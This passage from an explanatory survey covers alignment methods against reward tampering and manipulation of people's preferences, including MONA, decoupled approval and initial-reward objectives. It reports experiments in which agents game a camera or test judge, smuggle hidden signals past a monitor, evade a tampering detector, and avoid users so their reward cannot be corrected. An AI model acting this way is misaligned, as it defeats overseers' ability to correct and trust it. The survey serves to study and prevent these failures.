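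The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the feedback score, so the agent can change the score by pushing them. Small apples are worth 1. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
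| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| One-step approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| One-step approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on rewards it could not tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent gained nothing by moving the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so the best decoupled agent did as well as could be expected. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from switching to approval and a one-step horizon, before decoupling was added. Agents trained that way tampered when they came across the blocks on the way to an apple, but they didn't seek the blocks out. The comparison slightly overstates how well approval works, because the approval came from a network that had learned the task from secure rewards, and a human supervisor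 would know less.

The penalty for detected tampering failed. The detector caught every episode with tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it, but the agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Pushing blocks is a long way from changing someone's mind, and the theory's main assumption fits people badly. Exposure doesn't raise all of Bob's ratings by the same amount. It raises his rating of exposure and lowers his rating of being left alone. Suppose that he starts each round in his natural state, that the agent exposes him with probability p, and that he answers its question afterwards. His average ratings are

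- exposing him: 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100
- leaving him alone: −100p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 110p

Exposure has the higher average when p is above 11/31, or about 35%. Training with decoupled approval therefore teaches the agent to expose Bob every time if it starts above that threshold, and to stop exposing him if it starts below. Uesato and colleagues call actions that win approval for themselves *self-aggrandizing*. They suspect that decoupling can still work when the agent is unlikely enough to choose such actions, as it does here when p starts below 11/31. But asking Bob before he has seen anything works at every value of p.

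### MONA

*MONA*, from Google DeepMind, applies similar ideas to language models. At each step, the agent maximises

r = r^I + r^A

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's approval, based on how useful the action seems for the future. Although training looks only one step ahead, the agent can learn a long plan, but only by way of steps that look worthwhile to the overseer at the time.

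The target is *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high score by an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. The paper compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, two of them with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024:

- *Writing tests, then code.* The model writes test cases for a programming problem and then a program, which it must get through its own tests. A judge scores the tests for correctness but not for how much they cover. The cheat is to write tests that are correct but too easy.
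- *Loan applications.* The model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The data are rigged so that nationality always predicts the right answer. The cheat is to smuggle it into the rewrite.
- *Camera Dropbox.* A simple agent on a grid should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The cheat is to block the camera with one box and then score with both.

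Ordinary training produced the cheat in all three tasks, and MONA produced it in none. In the two language-model tasks, both methods received the same feedback at each step, so the difference came from whether training passed later rewards back to earlier steps. In the programming task, the ordinary agent had the higher measured score, but the MONA agent's programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. In the loan task, the ordinary agent learned to describe the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed the same.

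The programming task is the closest of the three to manipulating an overseer, because the agent's first action sets the standard for judging its second. But none of the tasks involves changing a person, and the researchers designed each one to contain a tempting cheat. They also told the model in the programming task to behave like a bad programmer at the start, so that training could improve it.

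One variant of the loan task also produced an effect like hindsight creep. After the agent rewrote the application, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the rewrite earned approval if that decision scored well. The agent soon learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewrite, and the frozen model picked up the signal. The training horizon was as short as before, but approval now depended on the result of the cheat. *MONA* warns that a prediction market could fail in a similar way. Traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would approve the rewrite without knowing why it would score well.

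Approval in a real system would have to come from a fallible person or model. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect approval signal with a learned one. In the data released with the original paper, an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of runs and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while an agent trained with MONA and perfect approval cheated in 0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath's best agent with learned approval never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of runs.

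That is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that rarely pushes a box into the hole has had little chance to discover the cheat. Heath attributes the poor performance to too little training, and the run used 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The learned signal also subtracted the estimated probability that the agent was cheating, so it relied partly on recognising the cheat, which MONA is meant to make unnecessary.

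### What a shorter horizon does to influence

Both methods rely on a one-step horizon. Researchers had disagreed about whether short horizons reduce or encourage influence, and Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two views by separating three effects.

A shorter horizon gives an agent fewer kinds of influence. If it takes ten conversations to talk someone out of a belief, an agent whose training episodes last only five can never carry out the whole plan and learn that it works.

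It also leaves the agent less time to benefit from influence. This is why an agent with a two-step horizon leaves Bob alone under real-time reward, even though it could expose him.

But an agent with a short horizon can overlook the long-term harm of its influence. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a recommender system can get a higher immediate reward by showing a user clickbait, but the user then becomes disillusioned with the recommendations and gives lower rewards from then on. An agent that looks only one step ahead and replans at each step chooses clickbait every time, while one that looks further ahead avoids it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

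The clickbait example rules out simply making agents as short-sighted as possible. MONA's approval term partly addresses the problem, since an overseer who expects clickbait to put users off can give it low approval in advance. This works only if the approval is strong enough to outweigh the immediate reward from the click and the overseer foresees the harm. The harm from a clickbait headline is easy enough to foresee, but very few people would have predicted what months of reassurance would do to Alice.

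### The limits of what the judge can recognise

Judging actions in advance sacrifices some performance. According to the Arbital essay, Arthur can perform no better than the less capable of Arthur and Hugh, because Arthur acts only on what looks good to both. In chess, for example, Arthur makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win.

*MONA* illustrates the loss with a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in their second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging in advance would probably have rated it poorly. In Go that would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is only a rough stand-in for what people want, a baffling move with a high score might be brilliant or a cheat, and the overseer can't tell which. Giving up the brilliant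 moves along with the cheats may be worth it if the cheats could be disastrous. *MONA* advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025, on the grounds that their mistakes were mostly detectable and fixable.

An agent restricted to plans that people approve of can still outperform them, because people can recognise many good plans that they couldn't have come up with. Christiano also suggests having Hugh judge smaller decisions. Hugh might not understand a chess program's final move, but he could still judge which lines of play it should examine next, and billions of sensible small choices could produce much better play than his own. He could also use one approval-directed agent to help him oversee a stronger one.

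Persuasion is harder to deal with, because Hugh has to hear about an action before he can judge it, and the description can mislead him or win him over even if nobody ever carries the action out. The MONA agent's remaining incentive to control its approval includes an incentive to persuade its rater in this way. *MONA* notes that letting the agent argue for its proposals would help the rater understand them but could make the problem worse. A more powerful search also makes it worse, because an agent that considers more proposals is more likely to find one that Hugh mistakenly rates highly.

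Christiano proposes making the search itself approval-directed. If Hugh would disapprove of Arthur looking for proposals that exploit Hugh's errors, Arthur won't look for them. This helps if Hugh can judge the steps of a search more reliably than its results. Otherwise, he will make his mistakes when judging the steps, where they may be harder to spot.

With a chatbot, the description and the action are usually the same text. An annotator has to read a flattering reply before approving it, so it flatters them before they can judge it. *MONA* says that it can't solve this kind of sycophancy, which takes only one step. A developer could ask someone other than the user to rate the reply, or show the rater a neutral summary. Flattery aimed at the user would probably work less well on someone else, but a false claim that the rater can't check would work just as well.

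Another limitation of judging in advance is that it protects Hugh's judgment only from the action he is judging. If Arthur consults the real Hugh each morning, Hugh gives his hundredth verdict after living with the results of the first ninety-nine. A one-step horizon removes Arthur's reason to exploit this, but Hugh's standards may still change as a side effect, and he will judge the next action by the new ones.

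## Fixing the overseer's preferences at a starting date

Changes in Hugh's standards would matter less if Arthur kept using the old ones. A designer could record what the overseer wants on some starting date and score everything the AI does by that record, however much the overseer changes afterwards. Carroll and colleagues call this objective *initial reward*. In their decision model, where the AI's actions can change a person's cognitive state θ, the score over three steps is

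U_IR(ξ) = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₀(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ₀(s₂, a₂, s₃)

and longer horizons add terms of the same form. Every term uses θ₀, the person's cognitive state at the start, whereas real-time reward uses θ₀, θ₁ and θ₂ in turn.

If Bob starts out with no taste for conspiracy theories, then under initial reward, exposing him to them at all ten steps earns −1,000 and leaving him alone earns 100, so the AI leaves him alone. Under real-time reward, the same ten exposures earned 800. Initial reward doesn't count the preferences Bob has after exposure, so the AI gains nothing by changing them. Similarly, an assistant scored by what Alice wanted when she first asked for help with her diet would keep refusing to order fast food, because it would get no reward for her later contentment.

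### Learning a reward function once

Developers can end up with something close to initial reward without intending to. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) divides alignment into learning from a user's feedback what to achieve and training an agent to achieve it. The paper proposes doing both at the same time, with the user giving feedback throughout. If developers finish the first task before starting the second, the agent optimises a reward function that reflects the user's preferences as they were when the user gave the feedback.

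Carroll and colleagues suggest that reward modelling can be read as fixing the overseer's preferences at a starting date. They imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a user named Charlie likes at a time when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. After training on long simulated conversations scored against those preferences, the chatbot would probably encourage the same patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them. In practice, reward modelling fits this description only loosely, because most reward models pool feedback from many people on many days.

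Freezing a reward model also creates a technical problem, because new feedback can no longer correct the model's errors. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from Ibarz and co-authors (2018), who froze a fully trained reward model for several Atari games and used it to train a new agent from scratch. As training went on, the agent's score according to the model rose while its actual game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model overrated. Continued feedback would let the user correct such errors, but it would also let the agent affect its score by influencing the user.

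### Planning with the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues, in their work on reward tampering, analyse a design that fixes the reward function only while the agent is planning. They credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber (2007), who was designing agents able to rewrite any part of their own code. Suppose the agent is planning at time k, the task ends at time m, and Θ_t specifies the reward function in use at time t. An ordinary agent maximises the expected value of

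R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_{k+2}) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m)

while an agent using *current-reward-function optimisation* maximises the expected value of

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k)

The second agent scores every future it considers with its current reward function, which removes the incentive to change that function to make high scores easier to get. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the ordinary agent changed its reward function so that it would be rewarded for both. An agent that scores the future with its current function, which rewards only rocks, gains nothing by adding a later reward for diamonds.

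The user can still correct the function while the agent is working. The agent might then carry rocks to the goal area for a while and later clear them out to make room for diamonds. What it does about this possibility depends on whether its planning takes future corrections into account:

- An agent that anticipates the correction can foresee that it would stop gathering rocks, which is bad by its current function. It therefore avoids the user and gathers rocks.
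- An agent that ignores the possibility plans as though it will always have its current function. It has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the squares that alter its function. It passes the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds as intended.

Leike and colleagues wrote that agents which plan with their current reward model have no incentive to change it. Everitt and colleagues' analysis supports this, but they add that such agents may have an incentive to stop anyone else from changing it. Only the agent that ignores future corrections has no incentive either to change the reward model or to stop others from changing it. They say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

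Their result also assumes that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This is reasonable for a program on the agent's computer but much less reasonable for a person's preferences, because people act on them. What Alice wants for dinner affects what she eats. Suppose her assistant is scored on what she eats in June, judged by what she wanted in January. The easiest way to raise the score may be to change what she wants in June. Her later preferences no longer set the standard, but they still affect the behaviour that the assistant is scored on.

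### Lock-in

An example from Carroll and colleagues shows how this can give an AI a reason to stop someone from changing. In a cooperative cooking game, a robot and a human earn points for finished dishes. The human also has preferences about which jobs to do, and comes to like whatever job they have been doing. At the start, they care about delivering plates and not at all about delivering onions.

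Suppose the human walks to an onion supply and could carry an onion to a pot on the way back. This would take almost no effort and help the team's score, but it would also give the human a taste for delivering onions, and they would then deliver fewer plates. That is a loss by their initial preferences, so a robot maximising initial reward has an incentive to block their way to the pot. Carroll and colleagues use the term *lock-in* for cases where an AI unnaturally keeps a person in one cognitive state. They adapted the term from discussions of societies whose values become entrenched.

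Lock-in can also happen as a side effect. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist on the starting date, and so rates every exposure to conspiracy theories +100 and every step of being left alone −100. The best policy is then to expose him every time. If he recovers, he no longer wants the conspiracy theories, but the AI still uses his old ratings, so it exposes him again and he relapses. It does this because those ratings reward exposure, regardless of what he believes afterward.

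The initial reward objective therefore protects Bob's natural preferences if they are recorded before he is influenced, but preserves his influenced preferences if they are recorded afterward. If an earlier recommender system had made him a conspiracy theorist, the objective would keep him one. Recording his preferences before any AI had affected him would avoid this, but it would also discard whatever he had learned since.

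### The would-be poet

An AI serving someone's initial preferences can still have a reason to move the person away from them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man, also called Derek, has one great ambition, to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he never pursues it. His AI assistant can motivate him to start, but once he lives as a poet he dislikes it, and rates each further step −10.

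Derek's initial preferences rank a life of poetry as the best outcome, so the assistant talks him into it and keeps encouraging him until the horizon ends. Derek preferred to be a poet, but that didn't mean he wanted to keep that preference. The assistant would do the same if he rated each step −1,000 instead of −10, which is why Carroll and colleagues say that optimizing initial reward can be arbitrarily bad when judged by real-time reward.

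Derek's preferences change because of the life he leads, but an AI might also change someone's preferences in order to satisfy the old ones. In another of the paper's examples, which Carroll and colleagues admit is somewhat implausible, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can get him to drink two units by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. This outcome scores 0, the best possible score, under his original preferences, but −5 under his new ones, because he is anxious and still short of his target.

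Initial reward also removes a benefit of long horizons. A recommender system that plans far enough ahead avoids clickbait under real-time reward, because its users' later disillusionment would lower its score. That disillusionment never affects the score under initial reward, so the system recommends clickbait at every horizon.

Derek wanted to be a poet despite the unhappiness, and people do sometimes value an achievement more than their own comfort. This is a fair reason for the assistant to help him begin, but a weaker reason to keep pushing him once he has tried the life and rejects it, especially if he had only a vague idea of how unhappy he would be. Under initial reward, he has no way to tell the assistant what he has learned since he started.

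### Relearning after the person has changed

The obvious response is to update the record from time to time. Carroll and colleagues analyse the extreme case, where the AI adopts the person's current preferences at every step and plans as though they will never change. They describe this as essentially the same as the version of current-reward-function optimisation that ignores future changes.

| Person at the start | AI that fixes preferences once | AI that fixes them again at every step |
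|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Influenced Bob | Keeps exposing him, even after a chance recovery | Keeps exposing him unless he happens to recover |
| Ambitious Derek | Keeps encouraging him to write | Encourages him until he is unhappy, then stops |

Relearning helps Derek, though only after the AI has talked him into a life he dislikes. If his ambition returned when he gave up poetry, the AI would start encouraging him again. Relearning does little for influenced Bob, because when the developers ask what he wants, he sincerely asks for more conspiracy theories, and they would record his answer correctly.

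Less frequent relearning is worse for Bob. Suppose that he has a 1% chance of recovering at each step, that the AI exposes him again as soon as he does, and that developers relearn his preferences once a year. Each time, they have about a 1% chance of catching him during a recovery, so they would take a hundred years on average to record the preferences of natural Bob. An AI that anticipated the relearning might also have a reason to make sure he was influenced that day, just as the agent in the grid had a reason to avoid the user.

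Relearning works best when the person can still object. Derek can object because, as a poet, he dislikes what is happening to him. Exposure to conspiracy theories makes Bob want more of them, which leaves him unable to object. Alice is closer to Bob, since months of soothing have left her content.

### Situations the person never imagined

The formula for initial reward requires R_θ₀ to give a value to every possible step, including steps in a world very unlike the one the person knew. Real preferences are not this complete. Alice asked her assistant to refuse unhealthy food, but her wishes at the time don't clearly settle what it should do if an illness left her badly underweight, or if a new drug made fast food harmless to her. She may never have considered either case.

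A learned reward model fills such gaps, because it returns a number for any input. Leike and colleagues note that machine learning models usually give meaningful predictions only for inputs like those in their training data. They add that many modern neural networks extrapolate in straight lines far from that data, so the estimated reward for an extreme situation can head towards plus or minus infinity. An agent that searches for high scores may therefore be drawn to situations about which the person had no opinion.

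Some of these gaps exist only because nobody asked Alice about a case on which she already had a view. More questions on the starting date would have filled them. Other gaps concern facts that nobody knew at the time. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* gives the example of an AI that helps a drug company improve the way a protein binds. The work looks harmless, but a dangerous pathogen that relies on a closely related binding mechanism might appear later, and the same help might then be undesirable. Even if the company had questioned its staff carefully beforehand, it could hardly have learned their considered view of a pathogen that didn't exist yet.

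Leike and colleagues suggest that an agent could detect unfamiliar situations and defer to a human. This is sensible, but the agent can only ask the present human, whom it may have changed. A designer who fixed Alice's preferences to avoid relying on her later judgment would have to rely on it in the cases the old preferences don't cover.

### When people ask to be held to their old wishes

In the cases so far, a designer freezes the preferences, but people sometimes want to freeze their own. Parfit describes a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes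 his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of the man asking for her consent as a corrupted later self, not as her husband.

Alice's first request has the same form, since she told her assistant to refuse *any* future request for unhealthy food. Her instruction would be useless if she could cancel it whenever she wanted a burger. Economists have long studied such arrangements. Robert Strotz (1955) pointed out that people who foresee abandoning a plan can commit themselves to it in advance, and Thomas Schelling (1985) studied how people enforce rules on themselves, often with someone else's help. Carroll and colleagues observe that an AI could be an unusually reliable helper if the person cannot switch it off, because it can commit to a plan in a way that people can't.

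The case for letting the earlier self decide is strongest when that self can foresee a specific threat to its judgment. The Russian expects wealth and middle age to corrupt him, and he makes his decision before either arrives. Parfit thought the Russian's wife could plausibly regard her promise as binding even against her husband's later request, because she made it to the young man, who cannot release her if he no longer exists. Treating the later request as decisive would also benefit anyone who managed to change the husband's mind, which is the problem initial reward is meant to avoid.

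But the middle-aged man may have learned, for example, that the peasants would lose the land to a moneylender within a year, or he may have children to feed. He also has to live with the decision, as Derek has to live as a poet. It is unclear why his ideals at twenty-five should have more authority than his ideals at fifteen, which he presumably outgrew without thinking himself corrupted. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) doubted that anyone can rationally make a decision that changes the self, because the basis for judging the decision changes too.

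Parfit's own discussion of rationality doesn't favour either the young Russian or his later self. Under what he called the present-aim theory, people should act on their current aims, without giving special weight to those they will have later. Carroll and colleagues consider this theory broadly equivalent to initial reward, perhaps with replanning. It gives the young Russian good reason to bind his later self, who has equally good reason to try to escape.

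The wife can also use judgment, unlike a fixed formula. She knows her husband and might be able to tell whether greed or new information had changed his mind, although she has promised to disregard the change either way. Her promise covers a single gift of land, whereas initial reward would apply his youthful preferences to everything the AI did for the rest of his life.

If a person's request is enough to make freezing his preferences legitimate, then freezing influenced Bob's is legitimate too, because he could make the same request as the Russian. He could say that his beliefs about the conspiracy are essential to him, and that if he ever stops holding them, the AI should treat him as a dupe and bring him back. Someone who would honour the Russian's request but not Bob's needs another reason for the difference, such as how each man came by his beliefs.

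### Fixing the target in order to test the system

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* also argues for assessing alignment against intentions or other targets fixed in advance, but for a different reason. In its view, people could otherwise call almost any bad result "unintended" after the event. "Misalignment" would then explain every failure, and no test could show that a system was free of it. The paper compares its proposed standard with negligence law, which judges an action by what someone could have known at the time.

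Its main example is an AI that invents the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2000. The AI might reasonably have counted as aligned by the intentions and knowledge of that year. But if Transformers later contributed to severe harm, the same AI would count as misaligned under a standard based on consequences, so the verdict would depend on when people judged it.

The argument is also useful against manipulation, where hindsight tends to err in the opposite direction. If Alice's final opinion decides whether her assistant was aligned, the assistant counts as aligned because she is content. A record of her original request would show that the assistant had stopped doing what she asked and had encouraged the opposite.

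This is a reason to write the target down before a test, but not to keep the same target forever. Developers could fix a target for one version of a system, assess the system against it, and choose a new target for the next version. The same paper says that AI may itself help to change people's values, an effect the paper calls *performative target shift*. For example, widespread use of AI might gradually make people more willing to accept AI systems that act independently. The targets would then drift from version to version with public opinion, and every version could still pass its own test. Comparing the successive targets would at least reveal the drift.

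A dated record is therefore more useful as a check on an AI than as its objective. An assistant that maximised Derek's initial preferences would keep pushing him to write, but a person who compared them with his present complaints would have a reason to investigate. However, the comparison can't show why preferences changed. Alice's preferences would differ from her original request in the same way whether her assistant had soothed her for months or her doctor had told her that the diet was no longer necessary.

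## Using what the overseer would have wanted had the AI not acted

A record of what Alice wanted in January leaves out everything she learns in February, from her assistant or her doctor. To keep what she learns from her doctor, a designer could score the assistant by what Alice would have wanted if the assistant had not acted. Her change of mind about the diet would then count, because her doctor would still have told her it was no longer necessary. The contentment produced by the assistant's months of soothing would be excluded, since she would not have been soothed without the assistant.

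### Three envelopes

Armstrong and colleagues introduce the idea with a thought experiment. A designer tells a new agent to maximise a reward function written on a piece of paper in an envelope. The instruction could refer to any of these:

- the function that someone wrote an hour ago
- the function that someone will write an hour from now
- the function that someone would have written an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on

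Only the function that someone will write an hour from now is riggable, meaning that the agent's behaviour can affect the expected result. The agent can write an easy function itself. It cannot change what someone wrote an hour ago or would have written in its absence. It could still put its own message in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from that message about what would otherwise have been there.

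Using the function the overseer wrote an hour ago amounts to fixing their preferences at a starting date. The function they would have written now, had the agent not acted, is just as safe from the agent's influence and gives the overseer another hour to think.

Armstrong and colleagues show how to do the same with any reward-learning process ρ. The designer chooses a default policy π. For each environment μ, which specifies how the world responds to whatever the agent does, the designer works out which histories h the default policy would produce and what the process would learn from each:

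P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

The resulting rule, η_π, assigns each reward function R a probability that depends only on the environment, not on the policy the agent actually follows, so the new process is uninfluenceable. The agent can still investigate, but only to find out which environment it is in, and so what it would have learned under the default policy.

In the example of the child choosing a career, there is a possible world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". No such rule existed for that world, because each answer required a different reward function. If the default policy is to ask the mother, the rule assigns that world the banker's reward function, whichever parent the child actually asks. The father's answer then matters only as evidence of what the mother would say.

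### The child's choice in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction on a grid of twelve squares. The agent starts next to some money, which is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, and a stethoscope, which is worth 1 under the doctor's. Each turn reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent asks a parent by walking to that parent's square, and the father is nearer than the mother. Until it asks, it gives each function a probability of ½.

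The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks. The counterfactual agent uses the construction above, with a default policy of walking straight to the mother. Armstrong and colleagues trained both kinds of agent 1,000 times in each set-up with Q-learning, a method for learning the value of each action by trial and error. They counted the mother's answer as correct.

| What the parents will say | Standard agent | True reward | Counterfactual agent | True reward |
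|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
| Each answer a separate coin flip | Asks the father and does as he says | 2.45 | Asks the mother and does as she says | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 |

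In the first case, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but still takes four extra turns to go and ask her, because its learning process treats the banker's function as certain only after she has said it.

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent has a reason not to ask. Until it asks, taking the money seems to be worth ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Either parent's answer would leave it with a function that gives it less than 1. An assistant that expects Alice to say no could have the same reason to avoid asking her.

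With the coin flips, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer, and expects to earn 5.2. But when the parents disagree, which happens half the time, it pursues the wrong career and earns −0.3, so its true average is 2.45.

That career is wrong only because Armstrong and colleagues scored both agents by the mother's answer. If the default policy had been to ask the father, both agents would have asked him and earned 5.2. The case where both parents say "doctor" is stronger evidence against the standard agent, because the agent gets the wrong answer by either parent's standard.

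In this example, the default policy still has to include asking someone. If it asked nobody, the construction would give each function a probability of ½ in every environment, and the counterfactual agent would take the money without asking, just as the standard agent did. If people would form and record their wishes without the AI's help, the default can be to do nothing. But if the AI learns by asking questions, the designer has to decide in advance whom it would ask and how. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, a process based on asking a parent also needs definitions of "asking" and "parent", which the designer has to supply.

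### Letting preferences develop without the AI

In the decision model where a person's cognitive state θ can change, Carroll and colleagues call the corresponding objective *natural shifts reward*. Over H steps, it is

U_NS(ξ) = Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

where t runs from 0 to H − 1 and π_noop is the do-nothing policy. Each step is scored by the cognitive states the person might have been in at that time if the AI had done nothing, weighted by their probabilities.

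If Bob starts out with no taste for conspiracy theories, he would keep his natural preferences without the AI, so the AI leaves him alone. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, he would recover after one step without the AI, so the objective scores the first step by his influenced preferences and later steps by his natural ones. Over three steps, the best plan is to expose him to conspiracy theories once and then stop, which earns 100 + 10 + 10 = 120. This differs from maximising initial reward, which would lead the AI to expose him at every step.

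The objective also prevents changes that people might welcome. The AI trainer never nudges Diana to exercise when she is tired, for the same reason that the AI leaves natural Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues object that this approach keeps the AI from helping anyone improve on the preferences they would have developed without it.

This approach also doesn't remove every incentive to influence people. If left alone, Derek would never try life as a poet and find that he dislikes it, so the AI keeps pushing him to write, as it does under initial reward. The AI keeps recommending clickbait too, because users who had never seen any wouldn't be disillusioned with it.

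Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter objective, which maximises real-time reward but allows only policies that leave the person's cognitive states developing exactly as they would have if the AI had done nothing. This rules out influence by definition, but in most of their examples the only policy it allows is doing nothing.

### Penalising changes in users' preferences

A softer version lets a system change people but penalises it for doing so. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) developed this for recommenders, systems that choose what users see. The researchers define some "safe shifts", changes in preferences that they somewhat trust, and penalise a recommender when the changes it causes depart from these.

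Ideally, a natural shift would be the change users would undergo if they could see all the available content and choose freely. No such users exist, so the study instead uses a recommender that picks items at random. The penalised system maximises the equally weighted sum of three scores for each item a user chooses: how well it fits the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had with the random recommender. An item that appeals only to preferences the system has created therefore scores poorly on the last two.

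The experiment used simulated users who gradually adopt preferences that are easier to satisfy. Users with certain preferences also choose more predictably, which gives a recommender an incentive to move users towards those preferences. The study compared recommenders that plan ahead with ones that consider only the next step.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
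|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next step only, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans ahead, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that plans ahead earned the most engagement and greatly changed users' preferences. Users would originally have placed almost no value on what they ended up choosing. The penalty kept their preferences much closer to the original ones but reduced engagement by about 30%.

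The higher sum is less impressive because the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise it. The more useful finding is that a system can estimate these scores without access to anyone's preferences. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on records of what users were shown and chose, then used it to predict how users would change under a new recommender. A penalised recommender trained entirely on these predictions scored 15.52 with the simulated users, almost as well as one trained on the users themselves.

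However, the model was least accurate for the unpenalised recommender, where accuracy mattered most. It estimated that this recommender, trained on the model's predictions, would score 7.17, but the true score was 3.36. The model still ranked the recommenders correctly, but a developer relying on its estimate would have greatly underestimated how much the unpenalised one changed people. Real users also change for reasons that the simulation left out, such as new beliefs about the world.

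The penalty applies to good changes as well as bad ones. The recommender loses points when it leads a user to a love of astronomy, just as it does when it leads a user to conspiracy theories. The study accepts this drawback for the sake of caution, since any list of safe shifts will leave out some harmless ones.

### Ignoring one route to the reward

A designer may want an AI to affect some things about a person but not others. A music service, for example, might reasonably try to earn its users' loyalty without trying to change their taste. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) offers a way to separate the two kinds of effect.

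They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate action could easily harm it. Political beliefs are an example, since it may be wrong for a designer even to rank them. The agent should therefore have no incentive to control them in any direction. If Z is the delicate variable and ā is a default action, the agent scores each possible action a by

E[U_{a, Z_ā}]

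This is the total reward the agent would expect if it took action a but Z developed as it would have after ā. The other effects of a still count. In a causal diagram, the method cuts the paths from the agent's action to its reward that pass through Z, which removes the agent's instrumental control incentive on Z.

The designer can estimate how Z would have developed by simulating a policy they trust, applying a rule about how Z usually changes, or assuming Z stays as it is now. Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals fit this scheme. Armstrong and colleagues use a default policy, while freezing a model of someone's preferences holds Z fixed. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the case where the agent's own policy determines Z, so the agent's influence through Z is not removed.

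In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and earns 10. If the person's position is delicate and the agent scores its plans as though the person will stay put, the short path looks blocked whatever the agent does, so it takes the long one.

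If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the agent adapts to changes it didn't try to cause. They also tested an agent that acts at random 10% of the time. It sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short path on purpose, which raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43.

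This is less reassuring when the delicate variable is an overseer's mind. Suppose Alice's assistant accidentally changes her and assumes at each step that she will stay as she is now. It then serves the changed Alice and has no reason to undo the change. A baseline that starts from the original Alice would avoid this, but the assistant would have to keep track of a hypothetical person who grows less like the real one over time.

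### Influence without an incentive

Removing an agent's incentive to change the delicate variable makes the agent safe only if the variable is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a hammer.

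Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender system that Krueger and co-authors had built. In it, users become more interested in whatever they see, and those who get good recommendations use the service more. Farquhar's team treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the system to influence their loyalty. All three ways of estimating the baseline slowed the drift in preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, and none added more than 15% to the training time.

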